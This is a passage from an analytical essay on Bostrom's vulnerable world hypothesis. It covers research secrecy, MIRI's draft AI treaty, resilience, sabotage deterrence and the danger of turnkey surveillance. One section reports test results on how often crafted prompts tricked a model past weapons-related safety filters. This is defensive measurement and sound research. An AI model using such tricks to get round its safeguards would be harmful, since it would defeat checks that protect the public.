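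Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing altogether. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. American physicists had by then been keeping their results secret for less than two years.

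Soviet spies had already warned of the British project before Flyorov wrote his letter. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's view that, without espionage, building it would have taken only another year or two. On that estimate, even perfect secrecy about the Manhattan Project would have extended the American monopoly only until about 1951.

### Secrets about bombs

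The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy compulsory, even for people who work out a weapon design themselves. The main test of this "born secret" rule came in 1979, when a magazine called The Progressive planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. In March a judge barred publication. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule violates the right to free speech.

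The lawsuit probably did more harm than the article would have. By going to court, officials confirmed that Morland was roughly right. They had kept the basic design from the public for 28 years, but by then four other countries had tested hydrogen bombs. No private group has built a hydrogen bomb since Morland's article appeared, which suggests that the main obstacle was getting nuclear material.

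The Nth Country Experiment, which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began in 1964, tested how well secrecy could keep others from designing an atomic bomb. The laboratory gave the task to three physicists with new doctorates and no access to classified information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably explode. They had a large advantage over the Manhattan Project because they knew a bomb was possible, which no government could have kept secret after Hiroshima.

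### Inventions and viruses

Secrecy orders on patents are a less visible way to control research. According to Scher and colleagues, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to disclose, publish or even use their inventions. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than 5,000 orders in force in 2010, and hundreds of orders over the decades have concerned cryptography.

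It is hard to judge how well secrecy orders work, because outsiders learn about them mainly when they fail. In 1978 officials imposed one on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within two months after a public protest. Orders mainly hurt inventors, who may lose years of sales or the chance to build on their own work. They also do not restrict foreigners who have the same idea.

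In 2011, biologists disagreed over whether to publish the full details of two studies. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In December, an American advisory board asked the journals Nature and Science to leave out the details. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full by June. Withholding the details was difficult partly because nobody had a workable way to share them only with the health officials and scientists who needed them.

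The details appeared in print four to six months later than they otherwise would have, but researchers also suspended this kind of flu work for about a year, and the dispute made the experiments famous.

American officials have since tried to make the decision earlier. They paused federal funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing risky proposals before paying for them. This seems much more sensible than arguing over a finished paper, because reviewers who turn down an experiment don't have to suppress its result. But it covers only researchers who apply for federal funding, and reviewers can't always predict which experiments will produce something dangerous.

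### What MIRI's treaty would stop people studying

MIRI's draft treaty would go much further than any of these measures. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop superintelligence, because better algorithms would gradually defeat any limit on hardware. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
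- ways to train AI across scattered computers, outside monitored sites
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's research restrictions could also cover approaches to AI unrelated to today's methods, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international office would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "banned". Members also could not fund, teach, publish or supervise banned research.

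Article IX covers enforcement. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is forbidden, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside some organizations.

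Monitoring researchers is practical only if few people need watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If two officials spent a day with each person twice a year, covering the 5,000 staff would take about 100 full-time interviewers, and covering the conference attendees would take 1,400. Covering 10 million people would take 200,000, a workforce on the scale of a secret police force.

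Interviewers can't know what people are thinking, so the draft adds other checks. Under Article X, whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and contracts that forbid them to speak would be void. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also check that developers use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This check seems better than an interview because inspectors look for ideas in use and don't need anyone to confess.

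Members could also demand to inspect a suspected site within 24 hours. But MIRI's *Summary* confirms that an executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, must approve the inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would go on spying on each other, but this veto is a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to reassure two governments that don't trust each other.

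### A few people with ordinary computers

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret research effort, but they admit that a small one working on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the decisive advance will come from this kind of work. He expects people experimenting with toy models to find and publish a new approach, after which tens of thousands of people around the world could build a superintelligence.

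None of MIRI's checks works well against a team of three friends. The interviewers would have to know whom to interview, there might be no large training run to inspect, and such a small team is unlikely to contain a whistleblower. If each member had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that anyone did would be about 1.5 percent.

The best reply is that a ban can be useful without catching everyone. Most researchers want a lawful career, and they make progress partly by reading each other's papers. If a ban cut research effort to 10 percent, the cautious end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, the 3.7 years until 16 H100s might match a month's work by a thousand of them would become 37 years. The assumption that progress would slow in proportion is also a guess, and one brilliant discovery could invalidate the estimate. A research ban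 may therefore be quite good at delaying progress but still unable to provide the near-certainty that premise 3 requires.

Part of the objection from free inquiry is that secrecy would make it hard to judge whether the ban was still a good idea. If the evidence about AI's dangers is secret, people outside the government have to take the danger on trust, and so does a legislator asked to renew the ban. Research into making AI safe often uses the same methods as research into making it more capable, so a strict ban would delay some of the safety work that is supposed to make the ban unnecessary. The ban would also prevent some useful inventions, and no one could measure that loss.

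The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to MIRI's and would open AI research to everybody. Kokotajlo fears that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make the public worse at judging AI's risks. He also hopes that companies would race less to find new algorithms if they couldn't keep them to themselves. The drawback is that hidden projects would immediately get any new algorithm. MIRI's approach would keep new algorithms from most hidden projects, but if American and Chinese officials were both watching the research, both governments would learn of them, and either might use them in secret.

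### Scanning what people ask AI

AI companies already do some monitoring that comes close to watching thought. People share half-formed plans and questions with AI models that they might not share with anyone else, and the company can use software to read all of it. Scher and colleagues mention that many AI companies check whether users are trying to make biological weapons. A company can use software to block an answer, and it can also refer serious cases to the police, as OpenAI does.

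The best published figures are for filters that block a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick the model, 86 percent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The filters also refused an additional 0.4 percent or so of ordinary conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24 percent.

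If one conversation in a million were a real attempt, the filters would wrongly refuse nearly 4,000 innocent people for each attempt. That error rate is tolerable when the penalty is an unhelpful answer, but would be absurd if each refusal led to a police visit. The test measured how well the filters resisted tricks, so it doesn't show what share of real plotters a company would notice.

OpenAI's record with the police doesn't fill this gap, because its best-known cases, in Brazil and Tumbler Ridge, concerned ordinary violence. Scher and colleagues doubt that present monitoring is comprehensive and think it may become less reliable as AI becomes more capable.

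Scanning for forbidden AI research would be much harder than scanning for weapons work, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a plague, while thousands of engineers ask every day how to make AI models train faster.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to hide them.

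By December, Anthropic was behaving very differently. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), it and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also changing their models, including internal ones, so that the models won't help develop new attacks on common cryptography.

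*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, and that it stayed secret for months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, feared that China might steal the work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their research at the agency's request.

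The companies that disclosed the weaknesses faced the same dilemma as Szilard. Banks, governments and software companies have to replace the weak cryptography, and few would hurry without a reason. The disclosing companies gave them part of the reason, saying that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them. A rival who reads this knows that there are weaknesses to find, much as the Livermore physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and also knows roughly where not to look.

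Saying so little also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to tell how bad the problem was. Bitcoin's price plunged, and one official told people not to hoard food.

The pause in research has taken up nearly two months at Anthropic, according to one of Reuters' sources, while some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, which might leave some foreign cryptographers unable to read their own results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, who told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," expects foreign companies to do the research instead.

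OpenAI's Sam Altman disagrees, and thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) takes a middle position. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

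Her distinction seems right here, because the secret has to last only until people have replaced the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Others will take longer, and messages already recorded will stay exposed, but each month of silence still reduces the harm. But if there is no defense against a weapon, a guardian would have to keep its recipe secret forever.

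### How long would a secret last?

History offers a few cases in which people found something in secret and others later found it for themselves.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design of the modern hydrogen bomb | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union, 1954 | 3 years |
| RSA encryption | Britain, 1973 | United States, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Britain, 1974 | United States, 1976 | 2 years |
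| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | United States, 1974 | Israel, published 1990 | 16 years |

These gaps are probably shorter than average, since the table can't include secrets that nobody has rediscovered. Still, most are only a few years, even though only a handful of people were working on each problem.

AI could greatly shorten the time before others make the same secret discovery. If one team would take 30 years on average to find something, the first of ten independent teams would find it in about three years, and the first of a thousand in about 11 days. Copies of the same AI model aren't independent, because they tend to try the same things and miss the same things. For the same reason, though, if one company's model has made a discovery, another model of similar ability will probably make it too, once somebody asks it to and pays for the computing. The secret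 would then last about as long as the first company's lead, which may be three months.

A guardian could try to stop people from asking dangerous questions, but it would first need to decide which ideas to forbid. A detailed list would show readers which research is most dangerous. A vague list, like the categories in MIRI's treaty, reveals little that experts don't already know, but it leaves researchers unsure what is legal. They would have to ask whether their work is allowed, and each answer would reveal more about what is forbidden.

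The 1940 committee avoided publishing a list of sensitive research by judging one paper at a time, so an author learned only that his own paper was sensitive. This depended on authors being willing to cooperate and trusting the reviewers. The NSA wants a similar role, in which it would see important codebreaking results first. But it also breaks codes itself, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was hiding a weakness to protect people or to exploit it. MIRI's treaty would give the role to an office with representatives from every member, which is fairer but would let many more people see the list.

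If AI systems do most of the rediscovering, though, the guardian may not have to watch so many people. AI systems need chips and electricity to think, whereas a physicist can think about bombs on a walk, as Szilard did. VandeHei reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break today's encryption with enough computing power. As long as dangerous discoveries take that much computing, a guardian could learn more from watching data centers than from interviewing mathematicians. That advantage would disappear once a model running on an ordinary computer could make the same discoveries.

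## Alternatives to watching everyone

Premise 5 is that only near-total monitoring can do the guardian's job. Bostrom defends it by looking for a technology that would defeat each alternative. Easy nukes alone would defeat secrecy, material controls and deterrence. Changing people's motives would work only if almost everyone's changed. Caution helps mainly against accidents, and only if no careless developer follows the first careful one.

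He still recommends starting with limited measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. For example, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesizers. Funding bodies could ask whether a project's findings would let less skilled people make biological weapons. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long.

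### Steering the order of inventions

One alternative, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order matters because a vaccine prevents much more harm if it arrives before the disease.

He would slow down research on laser isotope separation, for example, which uses lasers to enrich uranium. An enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier to produce bomb material in secret, while making nuclear power only slightly cheaper. Avoiding such research would keep enrichment hard to hide, which nuclear inspectors depend on. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs.

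This requires some ability to tell in advance which inventions are dangerous. Bostrom therefore gives the balls in his urn textures that hint at their color. He also ties some of them together, so that pulling one out drags others along. The ties are a difficulty because the biology that helps people design vaccines can also help them design diseases.

A researcher who avoids a dangerous topic delays its development only a little if somebody else takes it up. Delay also doesn't solve the problem if attackers keep their advantage over defenders however far technology advances.

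### Defenses that work without finding the attacker

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has developed a version of this idea called d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). He adds the condition that defenses should not give a central authority more power, because such authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes, for instance, that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic. His later essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds directly to the vulnerable world hypothesis. In it, he prefers protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") to finding every potential attacker ("hunt down all the wolves").

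He gives rough numbers for airborne diseases. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that quickly tell infected people to stay home might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. But a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, would not stop it.

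Buterin's first number has some support. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues found in 2022 that students in the best-ventilated Italian classrooms were about 80 percent less likely to catch Covid than students in classrooms without mechanical ventilation, a fivefold reduction. It is less certain how many people and buildings the measures would reach. If each of the three measures reached only 80 percent of the transmission it targets, the combined effect would fall from 18-fold to about sevenfold. A sevenfold reduction would have stopped the original strain of Covid, which each infected person passed to about three others, but not measles.

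Vaccines alone would probably be too slow. The first widely used Covid vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Suppose monitors notice a new disease when 10,000 people have it, and cases double every four days. In 100 days, cases would double 25 times, enough to infect everyone on Earth. If filters and tests slowed the doubling time to 20 days, cases would double only five times, to about 320,000, by the time the vaccine was ready.

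Defenses like these would also make the guardian's job easier. If it took 300 releases of a disease to devastate the world instead of one, a guardian facing 8,000 attempts could stop 99 percent of them and almost certainly prevent devastation. Filters also work against airborne diseases that nobody has described yet, whereas surveillance software works only if it recognizes the plot.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. This is a good objection to relying on drugs and vaccines, but a weaker one to air filters, which don't require a cure. Filters do little, however, against diseases that spread through food,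 water or insects. Buterin also concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize.

### Software, bombs and rival AIs

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in computer security. If everyone has AI that finds flaws in software, a company can find the flaws in its own product before releasing it. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a precedent in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Fuzzers, programs that search for bugs automatically, have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone can download one, yet they are now used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

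Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers have briefly had the advantage before, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such an advantage could last much longer for power grids and water plants, where operators may leave known flaws unfixed for years because the system can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Both sides could be right if new software gets safer while old infrastructure stays exposed.

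*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on whose costs AI cuts faster. Skill also seems to matter a good deal. In a test described in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), an AI system found all nine software flaws with tools that experts had spent months designing, and none without those tools. A large bank can hire such experts, but a small hospital probably can't. *Small models, big threats* (2026) similarly says that firms may lack the money and staff to use defenses that work in theory.

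There is no comparable defense against a nuclear explosion. The United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to shoot down incoming missiles, but never built a reliable system. Even a reliable one would not have stopped a bomb delivered by van.

Nobody has useful numbers for defense against a rival superintelligence. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories, the second strongest can at least install filters and sensors. His argument requires that the strongest AI does not control all physical security, cannot hack every defense at once, and cannot persuade people to stop defending themselves. All three conditions become doubtful if one AI is far ahead, so he wants powerful AI to spread widely enough to prevent such a lead. A guardian is supposed to be far ahead, so his plan is an alternative to having a guardian at all. Spreading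 powerful AI widely would also give it to more people who might misuse it.

Even so, a guardian could use some of his defenses. If buildings had good air filters, a disease designed by a small rival would be less dangerous, and the guardian could probably tolerate more hidden chips.

### Who would pay for resilience?

Researchers often call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures into those that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them, and remedy the damage. For an engineered disease, these could be DNA screening, air filters and vaccines.

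Official bodies increasingly favor resilience. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international research agenda, devotes a chapter to it. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 calls for stronger infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

Governments have done much less than they could to strengthen society's defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who would have to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must work together, and hospitals, schools and power companies must each improve their own defenses. By contrast, restricting a few AI companies may take only one order from a president.

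Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to alternatives such as air filtration. At Bostrom's price of $140 a person, the panopticon would cost a family of four $560 a year, enough to buy several portable air filters. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and laboratory equipment liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give them a reason to secure it, but a limited one, because no owner could pay for more than a tiny part of a disaster that killed millions.

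Lack of time may be a more serious problem. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original essay was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before anyone could build most of these defenses.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to deter states, not the apocalyptic residual (people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves). They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence first, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying.

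Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states would deter rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. The name comes from the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. States would start by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies, with missiles as a later step. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be hard to prevent, partly because a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

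MAIM would not require anyone to watch the general public, but it would still depend on surveillance. A state has to find a data center before it can sabotage it, and it has to know whether the data center is training a superintelligence or just answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want extensive spying on AI companies, inspections, and reliable records of where advanced chips are.

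They say satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, but Scher and Thiergart doubt this. The threat of sabotage would also give states a strong reason to hide and scatter their chips. Inspections would help only if states believed the findings would not be used to choose sabotage targets.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium on AI partly because nobody could verify it. MAIM has a milder version of the same problem. It can work despite some uncertainty if building superintelligence takes an enormous data center, which is hard to hide. If a small hidden cluster became enough, a state might learn of a rival's project too late to sabotage it.

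Sabotage would also delay a project only for a limited time. If computing power kept growing about 4.2-fold a year, a project that lost 90 percent of its chips would need about 1.6 years to regain its former position, assuming the chip factories survived. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. Attacking the factories as well would lengthen it, but would greatly increase the risk of war.

Even if MAIM works, it does not deter terrorists or small hostile states. To stop these groups, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on keeping chips and dangerous AI models away from them.

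### Watching inputs instead of people

Controlling chokepoints can largely replace monitoring people as a safeguard against nuclear weapons and dangerous AI. For AI, this works only until better algorithms make small computing clusters dangerous. Chokepoints help much less against biological weapons, and not at all against easy nukes.

Buterin suggests a form of chip control that would involve very little monitoring. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The approval would cover every such chip or none. In an emergency, withholding it could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin excludes consumer hardware because he doesn't want spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops.

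The three bodies would learn nothing about what anyone was computing, and they could not use the switch to favor one country or company. For the same reason, they could not stop a single dangerous project without stopping everyone else's. Any one of the three could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The switch would not affect chips made before it existed, so someone would still have to find those.

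Buterin would use the pause to build defenses, and thinks a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. That seems very optimistic for a job like refitting the world's buildings, which requires electricians as well as new ideas. Still, a short pause is much easier to enforce than a permanent limit, because hidden projects have less time to advance and algorithms have less time to improve.

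### Can restricting AI make people less safe?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against any reliance on nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting the number of people and organizations with powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licenses and bans on downloadable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so limits would require "increasingly draconian measures", such as government control over what researchers may publish. They conclude that governments should not begin imposing such limits. MIRI's researchers reason in much the same way but conclude that governments must restrict research. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation also favors shaping AI and strengthening resilience over trying to prevent AI's development, because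 compliance is hard to verify and countries want the benefits.

The second argument is that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If most businesses depend on a few approved models, one flaw can affect all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers can examine the models for dangers. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce may also neglect its other defenses and be unprepared when somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

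The objection is strongest against restrictions that replace resilience. A government can do both, for example by restricting chips while it installs air filters, and the restrictions may give it time to install them. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions would provide a few months at most, because downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Their estimate is for a world where developers publish their models and many companies can buy chips, so it is less relevant to a treaty that stopped frontier training everywhere, which would leave followers with no new models to copy. Even *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, which argues that dangerous hacking abilities have already spread, calls model restrictions necessary against attackers who will ignore other rules.

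The objection also depends on what AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models and competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may be impossible with open models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

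### General protection and likely dangers

Bostrom and his critics disagree partly because "does the job" in premise 5 can mean either protecting civilization whatever technologies are invented or making the total risk acceptably low.

Under the first meaning, the milder remedies fail because even together they would not stop easy nukes. But surveillance isn't fully general either. Bostrom claims only that surveillance and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities", and they could still miss a type 0 accident or the first person to use a new method.

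On the second meaning, the likelihood of each danger matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance that some technology will devastate civilization this century, and that the alternatives would prevent three-quarters of these disasters, leaving a 5 percent risk. If near-total monitoring would prevent 60 percent of the remaining disasters, it would lower the risk by three percentage points. Without the alternatives, it would lower the risk by 12 points. Premise 6 is therefore harder to defend when the alternatives are good, because surveillance then adds less protection to weigh against its own dangers.

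Defenders of surveillance have to show that a black ball that defeats the other measures is reasonably likely, that surveillance would stop it, and that governments must build the system before anyone can identify the danger. Bostrom argues the last point well. His panopticon would take many years to build, while a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction that leaves only hours or days to respond. He offers much less evidence on likelihood, and says that proving his hypothesis isn't his main purpose. This also matters for legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it is very easy to reject a belief in a danger that nobody can yet describe.

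Critics of global surveillance have to show that they can tell which dangers are likely. In 1932, the year before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, a sensible list of threats would probably not have included nuclear weapons. Filters and emergency stockpiles help against some unforeseen threats, but not against a bomb made from household objects. Critics also have to show that people would build the defenses in time. Nearly everyone already recognizes engineered diseases as a threat, yet most buildings still lack the air filtration and rapid testing that Buterin's estimate assumes.

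## The danger of a system that a tyranny could switch on

Premise 6 is that a guardian's protection outweighs the danger of the system itself. Much of that danger is that careful people might build the system and somebody worse might inherit it. Turnkey totalitarianism means a surveillance capacity that a government builds and restrains by law, but that could serve a tyranny at once if its controllers changed. The name comes from business, where a turnkey product is one that the buyer can use as soon as it is delivered.

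### Fifty years of the same warning

Senator Frank Church gave an early version of this warning in 1975, while leading a Senate investigation of American intelligence agencies. His committee published 14 reports and investigated spying on Martin Luther King Jr., among other subjects (Young, 2015, *40 years ago, Church Committee investigated Americans spying on Americans*). In a television interview quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *No Place to Hide*, Church called surveillance technology necessary for watching enemies abroad but warned that the government could turn it on Americans at any time. The Village Voice's *No Place to Hide* quotes his remedy, which was to keep the agencies within the law and properly supervised.

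Later versions rely less on supervision. *DIRNSA Fired* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a 1996 warning by Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, that democracies sometimes elect very bad people. Voters can normally remove them, but a government that could watch everything its opponents did might be "the last government we ever elect". Zimmermann concluded that governments should not deploy the technologies that would most help a police state.

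In 2012 William Binney, who had largely automated the National Security Agency's worldwide eavesdropping, told *Wired* that the United States was very close to "a turnkey totalitarian state". The digital rights group EFF (2012) reports that the agency's director denied having the equipment to collect Americans' emails inside the country, but says its own evidence about a monitoring center in an AT&T building contradicts him.

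Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, said that only policy restrained it. Popik's *Turnkey Tyranny* reproduces an interview in which Snowden predicted that a newly elected leader would "flip the switch" and cite some crisis as the reason. In an essay The Century Foundation published after the 2016 election, a former intelligence privacy official wrote that the reforms after Snowden had improved the agency but had not made it "tyrant-proof". The official considered American oversight the strongest in the world but thought it still depended largely on the good faith of the people running the agencies.

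American surveillance has grown enormously since 1975, and no dictator has used it to impose total tyranny. This shows that surveillance capacity doesn't automatically lead to tyranny, but it is weak evidence of safety. If the risk of tyranny were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 51 years would still be about 60 percent.

### A capacity and its use

*Architecture Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2010), by the surveillance researcher Julian Sanchez, compares two societies. In one, the police may install cameras and microphones in private homes after some legal process. In the other, every home must already contain them, and the police may switch them on after the same process. The law restrains the police equally in both, but abuse takes far less work in the second. If two officers needed a day to bug a home, bugging a million homes would occupy about 9,000 officers for a year, and people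 would notice, whereas one official might switch on a million existing cameras in an afternoon.

Convenience also increases lawful use. Sanchez quotes an executive at the phone company Sprint, which had given the police a website for locating phones. The police made 8 million requests in about a year, far more than the executive's staff could have handled by hand. One investigation can produce many requests, so the number of people located was certainly much smaller.

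A surveillance program can also continue after the law that authorized it expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and they collect many Americans' messages along the way. The law expired in June 2026, but a court had approved a one-year certification in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection may lawfully continue until a certification runs out.

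Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as March 17, 2027. He also reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official whom Sledge calls a loyalist, to briefly lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees now support renewal again. Legislators worried about who controlled the surveillance could let the law lapse, but that alone would not stop the collection until nine months later.

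### Ready before the warning

Bostrom takes this danger seriously and quotes Sanchez on it at length. Sanchez wrote the passage in a 2013 Cato Institute post against two defenders of the government's bulk collection of phone records. He imagines officials who use compulsory home cameras only with a warrant and obey the law scrupulously for years. He fears that the cameras would be hard to remove, and too powerful if people acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment gained control of them.

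Bostrom accepts that this risk is real, but argues that people may have to bear it because a government that waited for clear evidence of a threat would start far too late. Building the system and winning political support for it would take years, and there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom suggests that the government could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

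Keeping the system on standby would spare people constant monitoring, but it might not work well. Software has to learn from realistic data, and officers need practice. A system that had never run at full scale would probably miss a lot in its first days, when it would have to stop people from copying the new method. Full-scale rehearsals would help, but the government would be watching everybody during each one.

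Somebody would also have to decide within hours to switch the system on, perhaps without telling the public why, because an explanation could spread the method. Without an explanation, most people could not tell a real emergency from an invented one. A would-be tyrant could claim secret evidence of a black ball and switch the system on through the official procedure.

Bostrom replies that building early might reduce the risk of tyranny. A government that builds in a panic will probably skimp on safeguards, so a careful project started earlier could prevent a worse one. Whether he is right depends on how likely a panic is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful project has a 5 percent chance of leading to tyranny and a panicked one has a 30 percent chance. Building early is then safer only if, without it, the chance of a panicked project is above one in six.

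The reply also depends on the careful project keeping its safeguards in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 20 percent, waiting carries a 6 percent risk of tyranny, and building early seems slightly better at 5 percent. But if each crisis had a one-in-ten chance of turning the careful system into a tyranny, building early would carry a risk of about 7 percent. Bostrom adds in a note that even a system that works as intended might inspire other surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards.

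### Whether a tyranny could become permanent

A tyranny that never ends might be worse than most of the catastrophes a guardian is meant to prevent, though one that lasts a decade does limited damage by comparison. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that the figure involves guesswork.

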